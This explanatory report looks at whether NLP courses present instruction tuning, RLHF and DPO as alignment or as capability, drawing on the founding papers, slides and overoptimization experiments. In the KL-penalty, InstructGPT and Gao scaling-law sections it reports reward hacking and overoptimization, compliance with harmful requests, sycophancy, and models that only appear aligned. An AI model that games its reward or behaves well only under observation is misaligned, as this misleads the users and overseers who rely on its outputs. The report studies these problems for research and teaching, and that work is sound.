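# Whether RLHF and instruction tuning are taught as alignment or as capability in NLP courses

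## Instruction tuning, RLHF and the two meanings of alignment

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous quantity of web pages, books and code. The resulting base model can continue almost any passage but does not reliably answer questions. All later training is called post-training, and students' first introduction to it consists mostly of two methods. Instruction tuning, which many papers call supervised fine-tuning or SFT, trains the base model on pairs of instructions and good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes next. People compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to produce outputs that the second model scores highly.

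Natural language processing (NLP) courses have taught instruction tuning and RLHF since ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, and they can present the methods as alignment or as capability. OpenAI's alignment team wrote the paper that established the recipe, and a lecturer can explain what failure the team had in mind, how far the method fixes it and what it leaves unsolved. The same recipe also turned an awkward text predictor into a product that people use every day, and a lecturer can teach it as a set of steps for making a better chatbot. No published study seems to have measured which approach students are taught, so the evidence has to come from slides, textbooks, assignments and teachers' own accounts.

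The material reached classrooms in roughly the order it reached researchers. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) divides the years since ChatGPT into phases. In 2023 open projects copied the instruction-tuning step and tried to reproduce RLHF. In 2024 a shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), took over among open models. Training on verifiable rewards followed in 2025. In this method a program checks the answer, for instance by running tests on code, so no one has to train a model of human preferences. In 2026 the emphasis moved to models that act over many steps. Syllabuses may lag this chronology of research and products, but Yang's 2026 lecture *Post-training*, in Stanford's course CS224N, covers instruction tuning, RLHF, ChatGPT and DPO in that order.

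### From base model to assistant

Lambert illustrates the effect of post-training with the unfinished sentence "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, as a page of such facts might. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, named Bush in a full sentence and added the dates of his two terms. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, gives a starker example. When the base model GPT-3 was asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it returned three more story assignments, which is a sensible continuation if the request came from a web page of writing exercises but useless to anyone who wanted the story.

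Instruction tuning attacks this directly. People write good answers to sample requests, and developers train the model to give those answers high probability, one token at a time:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y^\star_t \mid x,\, y^\star_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y^\star$ the written answer, and $\pi_\theta$ the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to each next token. The loss is the same kind used in the original training, and only the data change. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts at this stage, some from OpenAI's API customers and some from about 40 contractors, who also wrote the answers.

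Instruction tuning also grew out of a second line of research, which matters for how NLP teachers come to it. Ouyang and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that other groups had fine-tuned models on large collections of public NLP tasks with instructions attached, and had measured the gain on tasks left out of training. Those groups used the method to raise scores on unseen tasks, so a lecturer can present it that way, without mentioning safety, and still report the literature accurately.

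Yang lists three limits of training on written answers: good answers are expensive to collect, open-ended requests have no single right answer, and the loss penalizes every wrong token equally, however bad the mistake. If the reference text calls *Avatar* a fantasy show, a model that writes "adventure" is penalized about as much as one that writes "musical". People find it easier to pick the better of two outputs than to write a perfect one, and they are more consistent at picking than at scoring outputs out of ten, so the next stage collects comparisons.

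### The reward model and its loss

Ouyang and colleagues showed their labelers between four and nine answers to one prompt and asked for a ranking. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. From such pairs the developers train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with its last layer changed so that it outputs one number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. The number has a defined meaning. The gap between two scores is the log odds that a person would prefer one answer to the other, an assumption that goes back to Bradley and Terry's 1952 model of paired comparisons:

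$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The subscripts stand for winner and loser. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all the pairs.

Yang compares two summaries of a news report about a small earthquake in San Francisco. One covers the minor damage and the lack of injuries. The other is about the Bay Area's good weather and its risk of earthquakes and wildfires. The labeler prefers the first. In made-up numbers, an untrained reward model might score the first summary 0.2 and the second 1.2. The gap is −1, so the predicted chance of the labeler's choice is $\sigma(-1) = 0.27$ and the loss is $-\ln 0.27 = 1.31$. If training swaps the scores, the gap becomes +1, the predicted chance rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. At a gap of 3, the chance is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05, so widening the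 gap further would reduce the loss very little. The loss depends only on the gap, so adding ten to both scores would not change it. For that reason, Ouyang and colleagues shift the scores before the next stage so that their labelers' own answers average zero.

The loss has no term for truth or harm, so either can enter only through the labelers' choices. If labelers tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the reward model will learn that too. Labelers also disagree. Ouyang and colleagues found that theirs agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and to save money they had only one labeler judge most comparisons. The reward model gives each answer a single score, which averages over these disagreements.

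### The RLHF objective

In the last stage the instruction-tuned model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO in the case of InstructGPT, makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score is not the whole reward. Developers subtract a charge for moving away from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

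The average log ratio over the model's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, hence the name KL penalty. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.2 and an answer scores 1.2, but the model is now 150 times as likely to produce it as the starting model was. The log of 150 is about 5, so the penalty is 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 and the net reward is 0.2. A plainer answer that scores 0.5 and is just as likely as before has no penalty, so its net reward is higher, at 0.5.

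The penalty for moving away from the starting model guards against flaws in the reward model. The reward model learned from answers that resembled the starting model's, so its scores deserve less trust as the answers drift away from those. With enough optimization, the model finds outputs that score well but that people would dislike. Getting a high reward in a way the designer did not want is called reward hacking. In reward-model overoptimization, the score keeps rising past some point in training while true quality falls. Ouyang and colleagues say they added the penalty to mitigate overoptimization, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, add that it keeps the model's answers varied. It is therefore useful to check how a lecture explains the penalty. The lecture may describe it as "don't change the model too much", which is true, or admit that the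 reward is a flawed proxy and will fail if optimized too hard.

### DPO: the same objective without a separate reward model

PPO is expensive and temperamental, and Rafailov and colleagues found a way round it. The objective above has an exact solution. The best possible model takes the starting model, multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one:

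$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.2, a one-point advantage in score multiplies the odds of one answer over another by $e^5$, or about 148. No one can compute the rescaling factor $Z(x)$ in practice, because it sums over every possible answer. But the equation also runs backwards. Take logs, rearrange, and the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

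The awkward term depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both answers in a comparison and vanishes from the gap between them. Let the model in training stand in for the ideal one, and write $g(y)$ for the log ratio that remains, $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Put $\beta g$ in place of the score in the reward model's pairwise loss and the result is the DPO loss:

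$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)$$

If the model now gives the winning answer twelve times its starting probability and the losing answer one-twelfth of its starting probability, then with $\beta$ again at 0.2 the gap is about 1 and the loss about 0.31, as in the earthquake example. The language model now takes the place of the reward model, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in the comparison with the starting model.

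Rafailov and colleagues write that DPO "implicitly optimizes the same objective" as RLHF. The two share an optimum if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, but in practice DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons while RLHF keeps scoring new answers. Lambert, who has built several models with DPO, estimates that it achieves about 80% or more of the final performance with far less effort. A lecturer who moves from RLHF to DPO can remove a box from the diagram, but both methods, commonly called preference training, still learn from labelers' judgements, including their mistakes.

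### Alignment to user intent and alignment as a safety problem

Papers on all these methods call them alignment, but the word has at least two senses. In 2023, as chatbots were drawing NLP researchers into the subject, ruiqizhong wrote in *Explaining AI Alignment as an NLPer* that some of them took "AI alignment" to mean preventing AI systems from taking over the world and others to mean optimizing for human ratings.

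In the narrow sense, alignment means matching user intent, so that the model does what the user asked. Ouyang and colleagues observe that language models produce text that is false, toxic or unhelpful, and conclude that such models "are not aligned with their users". In the broad sense, alignment is the safety problem of ensuring that AI systems, including ones more capable than the people overseeing them, pursue what people want and do not cause harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines alignment similarly and distinguishes two ways it can fail. Designers may specify the wrong goal, or they may specify the right one and get a system that learned something else. Preference training partly addresses the difficulty of specifying the goal, but a comparison of two outputs gives little evidence about what the model would do in a situation that no labeler has seen.

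Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, trace the phrase "AI alignment" to about 2016 and to writing about the risks of very advanced future systems, so the narrow sense is the newer one. They distinguish three concepts. Task reliability means that a system does what its developers and users want, and they put the InstructGPT paper in this category. Social judiciousness concerns systems that create or worsen bad trends in society, and takeover avoidance concerns powerful systems that pursue undesirable ends. The narrow sense used here is their task reliability, and the broad sense covers the other two. Grouping those two is a simplification, because people who worry about bias and people who worry about takeover often want different research. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes finer distinctions. Following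 Gabriel (2020), it separates instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values as possible targets, and it argues that a system aligned to its target may still harm society.

Whether a course teaches RLHF as alignment or as capability depends heavily on which sense of alignment is meant. If alignment means fulfilling the designer's goal, ruiqizhong points out, then a classifier that reads "I like the product" as a complaint is misaligned, and nearly all AI research is alignment research. He therefore excludes work that merely makes a system more capable, which leaves mostly the problems of deciding what to optimize when people want different things and judging outputs on tasks where the system outperforms its judges. Jha and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about task reliability, under which aligning a system amounts to making it better at its tasks. A lecturer who uses this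 narrow sense and teaches RLHF as a way to build better assistants is therefore not mistaken, because both descriptions apply. The two differ only in the broad sense, where a more competent system can be more dangerous. For example, Jha and colleagues note that a model that makes up fewer facts is a pure gain in task reliability, but someone worried about takeover may not welcome it without other safeguards.

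Researchers disagree about how sharply to draw the line. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* disputes the complaint, made by people in the safety community, that RLHF mainly makes AI more useful and profitable, partly because the engineering experience will help with later alignment methods that look nothing like RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues argue similarly. They grant that they are not directly addressing the problems that arise only with superhuman systems, but RLHF is a building block in several proposals for aligning such systems. Casper, in *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term*, shares Paul Christiano's worry that the public will come to equate alignment with making chatbots inoffensive, but objects to treating work on existential safety as a separate enterprise. These are reasons to teach RLHF as part of alignment in the broad sense, provided students also learn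 which problems it does not address.

The two senses can also conflict in the same answer. Ouyang and colleagues write that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models is that they mostly follow instructions even when doing so could cause harm. If a user asks for help with a fraud and the model provides it, the model is aligned with his intent but helps cause harm.

Yang prints the sentence "Language models are not aligned with user intent" on two consecutive slides, crediting the InstructGPT paper, with "Finetuning to the rescue!" underneath. The sentence is accurate, but it uses alignment in the narrow sense, judging a base model by whether it does what the user wants, and the next line offers fine-tuning as the remedy. It also omits the InstructGPT paper's somewhat wider idea of intent, which included unstated wishes such as truthfulness and the avoidance of harm. A student who met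 the word alignment only there would reasonably take it to mean fine-tuning. The sentence does not cover overseers who cannot judge the work, or a system that behaves well only under observation.

### Five marks and three grades

One sentence is weak evidence about a whole course, so this report compares course materials on five points that distinguish a lecture on the training recipe from one that also covers its purpose and limits. The points are the reason the lecturer gives for the methods, harmful output, overoptimization, sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy) and open alignment problems, meaning those that preference training does not solve. Each piece of material is graded on each point as *absent* if the text has nothing on it, *named* if the term or bare claim appears, or *explained* if the text gives a mechanism or data.

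| Mark | Named | Explained |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the methods | A line such as "align the model with users" | Why next-token prediction gives unhelpful or unsafe answers, or why designers cannot simply write down the reward |
| Harmful output | "Toxic", "harmless" or "safety" in a list | Figures for harmful answers before and after training, or the conflict between obeying a user and refusing |
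| Overoptimization | The term, or "reward hacking", in a bullet | How a model exploits an imperfect reward model, or a curve of score against true quality |
| Sycophancy | The term or a plain equivalent | How raters' liking for agreement passes into the model, or a measurement of it |
| Open alignment problems | A remark that alignment remains unsolved, or the name of one problem | Why comparisons fail when people cannot judge the work, or an experiment on models that only appear aligned |

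The KL penalty illustrates the grades. Overoptimization is absent if the slides contain only the formula and a remark that the model should stay close to its starting point. It is named if a bullet reads "prevents reward hacking", and explained if a plot shows the reward model's score rising while people's opinion of the answers falls. For the reason behind the methods, the sense of alignment matters as well as the grade, because a lecturer can explain thoroughly why base models make poor assistants while using only the narrow sense.

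Most of the evidence is the text of a deck, the published slides of one lecture. That text omits pictures and everything the lecturer said aloud. In Yang's deck, the text of two consecutive slides is only the title "InstructGPT" and a slide number, though the slides may have shown a results chart or sample outputs. "Absent" therefore means absent from the text. The errors mostly understate what a lecture covered. When a plot has no caption, a topic the lecture explained can look merely named, and one it named can look absent. "Explained" is the more reliable finding, because students could at least read the mechanism on the slide, while a single "absent" proves little about what was taught.

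## What the original papers said the methods were for

Researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic developed RLHF in a series of papers on learning from human preferences between 2017 and 2022. In nearly all of them, they gave both a safety reason and a practical reason for the work, but they mostly tested the practical one. The researchers who developed instruction tuning on public datasets aimed instead to improve performance on tasks outside the training data.

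### Robots, stories and summaries

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) opens with the example of using reinforcement learning to teach a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. The designer has to supply a reward function, a formula that turns the robot's sensor readings into a score, and it is not clear how to write one for these tasks. A simple formula that roughly captures the goal often produces a robot that maximizes the score without doing what the designer wanted. The paper connects this difficulty to "concerns about misalignment between our values and the objectives of our RL systems", citing Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

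The researchers showed people two clips of an agent's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A reward model learned from the choices while the agent trained against it. On simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. A simulated robot learned to do backflips, a behavior that is hard to define with a formula, from about 900 comparisons collected in less than an hour.

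Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works when people can recognize good behavior but not demonstrate it, accepts feedback from non-experts, scales to large problems and needs little feedback. Someone interested only in better robots could share all four goals. They return to safety in their last paragraph, where they hope to see powerful systems working "in the service of complex human values rather than low-complexity goals".

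In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text. They trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue passages from books cheerfully or with vivid physical detail, and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. With 5,000 comparisons, labelers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's in 88% of cases for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Summarization went less well because the model mostly learned to copy sentences from the source, which the labelers rewarded but the researchers had not wanted.

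Ziegler and colleagues call their work "important both from a capability and safety perspective" in their conclusion and make each case separately. For capability, they argue that training on human examples does not correct the mistakes a model makes when it writes on its own. Automatic scores such as ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary, are poor substitutes for a reader's opinion. Dialogue is harder still, because it is difficult to define a conversation's goal without the person in it.

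On safety, Ziegler and colleagues look ahead to proposals such as debate and amplification, in which AI systems would help people judge work they could not judge unaided. These proposals require people and models to exchange complicated ideas in ordinary language, so training language models on human preferences is a step towards them. The experiments could not test this argument, and Ziegler and colleagues say language models were probably not ready to do such tasks in full.

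A year later, largely the same group made a much stronger practical case. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. People preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate the references.

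The abstract of "Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" and nearly all its experiments concern the quality of summaries, so a lecturer who presents the paper as a summarization result is describing what it measured. The safety motive appears after the list of contributions, where Stiennon and colleagues describe the methods as "motivated in part by longer-term concerns about the misalignment of AI systems". They argue that when a summarizer makes up a fact, the error is easy to spot and does little harm, but that more powerful systems will probably make subtler mistakes on more important tasks. In the discussion, they say they are particularly interested in tasks whose results people cannot easily evaluate.

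### Anthropic's definition of an aligned assistant

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) give safety as their main motivation in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They begin by saying that current models are difficult to understand, predict and control, and warn that these problems "might produce truly devastating results" once systems are more powerful and more widely used. They define an aligned AI as helpful, honest and harmless. OpenAI used a similar framework for InstructGPT a few months later.

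Helpfulness is close to a product goal, but honesty and harmlessness include things a satisfied customer might never notice. Askell and colleagues want a model to be truthful about its own abilities and, as far as possible, its internal state. They do not count merely imitating the answers of a humble-sounding expert as honesty. A harmless model also refuses requests for help with dangerous acts.

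The paper gives several reasons for studying alignment in a general assistant. One responds to researchers who expect aligning extremely capable systems to be a qualitatively different problem. Askell and colleagues share that worry but think the best starting point is a model aligned at today's level of capability, which researchers could then study as it scales and try to break. If they and others kept failing even at this, the failure would be of little use to a team that wanted only a product, but it would be a persuasive argument for spending more on alignment and for more caution about building and deploying larger models.

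"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" also measured the "alignment tax", the ordinary performance a developer gives up by aligning a model. A 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations improved models' results on the paper's tests of helpfulness, honesty and harm. The prompt made small models somewhat worse at other tasks but had almost no such effect on large ones.

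### Instruction tuning and scores on unseen tasks

The groups that fine-tuned models on public NLP datasets wanted better scores on unseen tasks, as their papers' titles show. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei and colleagues, 2021) introduced FLAN, and *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh and colleagues, 2021) introduced T0. "Zero-shot" means that the model receives an instruction but no worked examples. *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (Mishra and colleagues, 2021) was the forerunner of a larger collection, Super-NaturalInstructions.

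Ouyang and colleagues compared this kind of training with their own. They fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) on about a million examples from FLAN and, separately, on about a million from T0. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79%.

The OpenAI team attributes the gap to what customers used its models for. Public datasets favor tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering, but those made up only about 18% of customer use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The team criticized the public datasets for preparing models badly for real users, not on safety grounds.

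### What InstructGPT improved

Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters from GPT-3. They used 13,000 prompts for instruction tuning, 33,000 to train the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. In the main test, labelers judged which answers were better on prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data.

Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to the GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully chosen prompt with examples. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The test prompts came mostly from people who were using earlier InstructGPT models, which biases the comparison against GPT-3. But labelers also preferred InstructGPT on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and so did a second group of labelers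 who had supplied no training data.

The gains in truthfulness were more modest. When an answer should draw only on a supplied text, as in summarization, GPT-3 made up information 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%. Ouyang and colleagues write in their introduction that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. In the results section, they call the improvements "small but significant".

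One exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 of the same size. In the paper's best-known result, labelers preferred this same model's answers to those of the much larger GPT-3. Preference training can therefore make people like a model's answers more without making the model more truthful.

When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. This advantage disappeared without the instruction, and when told to be toxic, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. Bias did not improve on either of two benchmarks, and telling InstructGPT to be respectful made its bias score worse.

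The toxicity results fit a model that has become better at following instructions, whatever the instructions are. Ziegler and colleagues had already seen that the method trains a model toward whatever the reward favors. A bug in their code reversed the sign of the reward, and while the researchers slept the model learned to produce fluent, sexually explicit text, which their labelers had been told to rate very low.

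There is good evidence for reading the InstructGPT paper as capability research. Training the largest model with RLHF took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3 itself. Ouyang and colleagues report that RLHF made models more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size would have. They conclude that, at least for their customers' tasks, investing more in alignment was a better use of money than training larger models.

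The evidence for the safety reading lies more in how the InstructGPT team ran the project and what they wanted from it. They screened labelers for the ability to spot harmful outputs. In training they put helpfulness first, but in the final evaluations they asked labelers to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness, "since this is what we really care about". They saw work on current models as a way to learn which alignment techniques hold up, and thought more abstract research had lacked this feedback.

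Ouyang and colleagues also worried about the alignment tax, because RLHF at first lowered the model's scores on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing some of the original next-token training back in recovered most of the loss. They cared about this because people have an incentive to use a more capable unaligned model if alignment makes a model noticeably worse at some tasks, whereas a product team would want the scores back only because customers would miss them.

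In a footnote, Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that companies commonly fine-tune models on human data. They say these companies want good performance on their own use case, whereas the paper's purpose is "advancing the alignment of general-purpose ML models". By this account, the two kinds of work differ in aim and could not be told apart from the training alone.

### Harmlessness as a separate target

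InstructGPT's labelers took potential harm into account, but Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the training had no separate target for it. They collected two sets of comparisons at Anthropic. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for help with ordinary text tasks and chose the better of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to get the model to use toxic language or help plan a bank robbery, for example, and chose the more harmful reply.

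Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained to judge only one did much worse than chance on the other, because harmless refusals can be useless and useful answers can be dangerous. A reward model trained on both sets of data learned to favor helping when appropriate and politely refusing otherwise. Assistants trained only to be helpful were far easier to provoke into harmful replies than those trained to be both helpful and harmless.

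Bai and colleagues also asked whether alignment training reduces capability. Small models became much less capable after RLHF, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better on zero-shot NLP tests, and models that had already trained on code became better at programming. Bai and colleagues call these gains alignment bonuses and conclude that there is "little reason to deploy models that have not been finetuned for alignment". This is good news for someone worried about safety, since companies will adopt the safer model of their own accord, but it would also help a company sell its models.

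*Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's next step, started with an assistant that the company's researchers had trained by RLHF on helpfulness comparisons alone, and aimed to make it harmless as well without human labels for harm. The model criticizes and revises its own answers against a short written list of principles. Then a model, in place of a crowdworker, judges which of two answers is less harmful, and those judgments train the reward model. The researchers had motives of both kinds. They wanted supervision that could keep up as AI systems improve, and fewer evasive answers, which annoy users.

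The concern about more powerful future systems appears in all six human-feedback papers, but often far from the parts people read first.

| Paper | Purpose in the abstract | Where concern about more powerful systems appears | What the main experiments measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Communicating complex goals to learning systems | Second paragraph of the introduction | Performance on games and robot tasks for a given amount of feedback |
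| Ziegler and colleagues | Making reinforcement learning practical and safe | Conclusion | Labelers' preferences between texts |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Better summaries | End of the introduction, and the discussion | Preference over human-written summaries |
| Askell and colleagues | An assistant aligned with human values | First paragraph of the introduction | Accuracy at picking the better response, by model size |
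| Ouyang and colleagues | Following user intent | Discussion | Labelers' preferences, then truthfulness, toxicity and bias |
| Bai and colleagues | A helpful and harmless assistant | Related work, briefly | Helpfulness, harmlessness and standard NLP tests |

A lecturer who builds a slide from the InstructGPT abstract, the three-step diagram and the chart of win rates will be accurate but will unintentionally leave out the long-term motive. The same is true of the summarization paper. The motive is hard to miss in Askell and colleagues' paper because it opens the introduction.

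### Did RLHF mainly speed up products?

Paul Christiano co-authored the robotics paper, both summarization papers and InstructGPT. In his 2023 essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he replied to critics who think RLHF mainly made AI more useful and so hastened the arrival of dangerous systems.

The critics are right about usefulness, as the win rates above show. Whether RLHF hastened anything depends on what companies would have done without it, and the InstructGPT comparisons help a little with that question. A good prompt with examples made GPT-3 noticeably better, fine-tuning it on FLAN or T0 did about as well as the prompt, and instruction tuning on OpenAI's own written answers did better than either. The full InstructGPT, which added RLHF, beat that instruction-tuned model about 73% of the time.

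Bai and colleagues describe how, at about the same time, the LaMDA team was fine-tuning its dialogue model for helpful, safe and factually grounded conversation using supervised methods and no reinforcement learning. So a company without RLHF would probably still have had a usable assistant, though a clearly worse one. Win rates cannot measure the money and attention that followed ChatGPT, and any large acceleration would have come through those.

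Some evidence supports Christiano's expectation that experience with RLHF will help with later alignment methods. Ouyang and colleagues cite work on summarizing whole books, where RLHF was a central method and people could not easily check the summaries directly. *Constitutional AI* kept preference training but replaced human judgments of harm with a model's.

But companies that wanted better chatbots would have built much of the same technology for their own reasons. Christiano therefore has to show that safety researchers gained something they would otherwise have lacked or gained later, and his critics have to show the same for companies. The founding papers don't settle either point.

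Success was also bound to be hard to interpret under Askell and colleagues' plan. They said persistent failure would argue for caution, but RLHF did not persistently fail on the measures people could check. Each gain gave researchers a better baseline to study and companies a better reason to deploy.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

*Safetywashing* (2024), a meta-analysis, examines whether safety scores measure anything apart from general ability. It compares safety benchmarks with general capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, across dozens of models. Many of the safety benchmarks correlate highly with those capabilities and with training compute, the amount of calculation used to train each model.

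If twenty models rank in nearly the same order on a truthfulness test and a general-knowledge exam, a company that simply trains a larger model can expect a higher truthfulness score, and can announce progress on safety without having done any safety research. The paper's title refers to this misrepresentation, whether or not it is intentional. As a remedy, the paper proposes defining safety research as work towards goals that are "empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements".

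The founding papers meet this standard unevenly. Labelers' preferences are the hardest measure to separate from capability. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, people preferred the summaries of the larger of two models trained on human feedback, so a rising win rate can reflect scale as well as alignment. Truthfulness is only partly separable, since Bai and colleagues found that RLHF's benefit on TruthfulQA grew with the size of the model.

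The best evidence in these papers that preference training can improve safety as distinct from usefulness, at least for harms that crowdworkers can recognize, comes from Bai and colleagues. Their assistants trained on comparisons of both helpfulness and harmlessness remained very helpful and were much harder to provoke into harmful responses than those trained on helpfulness alone. General ability is unlikely to explain the difference, because the two kinds of assistant differed in what their training rewarded.

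The correlations have limits too. The companies with the most computing power may also do the most safety training, so capability and safety scores could rise together even if capability alone did nothing for safety. A score that tracks capability can still matter, because halving the rate of invented facts protects users wherever the improvement came from. *Safetywashing* is more about who should get the credit for such an improvement than about whether it is worth having.

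The 2026 classification by Jha and colleagues reaches a similar conclusion, placing InstructGPT under task reliability. That category fits what Ouyang and colleagues measured, which was mostly whether the model did what customers wanted, but it fits less well with their stated aim of finding methods "that work for future AI systems".

RLHF is both an alignment method and a capability method. Researchers with safety motives developed it for language models, and it made those models much more useful, so a lecturer can accurately teach it as either. The lecturer still has to choose how much of the safety motivation to cover. Ouyang and colleagues' toxicity results would fit in one line beneath the chart of win rates, and would show students that a more obedient model is safer only when its instructions are safe.

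The FLAN and T0 papers give no safety motive for instruction tuning, so a lecturer who teaches it through them isn't leaving one out. But if the lecture goes on to RLHF and presents it only as a way to make a better chatbot, it omits the safety motive that the RLHF researchers stated.

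## What experiments show about the limits of preference training

The founding papers mostly measured whether people preferred the trained models' answers. These measurements gave little evidence about what happens when the preferences people express, or a model of those preferences, differ from what people want. Later experiments tested this directly, and a lecture on the limits of RLHF would draw on them.

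### Overoptimization, measured

Researchers had often seen answers get worse when a model trained too hard against its reward model, but measuring the decline takes many human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used 90,000 of the pairs to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a language model against one of the smaller reward models and tracked the scores that both it and the gold model gave the answers.

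They optimized with PPO reinforcement learning, as in InstructGPT, and with best-of-$n$ sampling, which doesn't train the language model further. Instead, the language model writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest.

To compare runs, Gao and colleagues needed a measure of how far optimization had moved the model from its starting point. They used the square root of the KL divergence:

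$$d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

For best-of-$n$ the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 5.9 and a distance of about 2.4. The gold score, set to zero at the start, followed two simple curves:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ controls the early gain and $\beta$ controls how quickly the gain turns into a loss. The strength of the KL penalty is also written $\beta$, but it is a different quantity.

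With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, best-of-$n$ raises the gold score by $2 \times 0.8 = 1.6$ at $d = 2$. The gain peaks at $d = 5$, at $5 \times 0.5 = 2.5$. By $d = 8$ it has fallen back to 1.6, and at $d = 10$ the answers are no better than those of the model before any optimization. The small reward model's own score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady progress. In general, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and vanishes at $d = \alpha/\beta$.

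These values make the arithmetic easy, but reaching $d = 5$ by sampling would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. A cruder reward model, with $\beta = 0.25$, would peak at $d = 2$, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. The reinforcement learning curve falls more gently. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gain peaks at about 1.36 when $d \approx 2.7$ and returns to zero at $d \approx 7.4$.

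Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then found that it still held up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula is flawed near the origin, where its slope is infinite. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so they could withstand more optimization. More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. Enlarging the language model itself from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters had little effect on the distance at which quality peaked or on the gap between the two scores.

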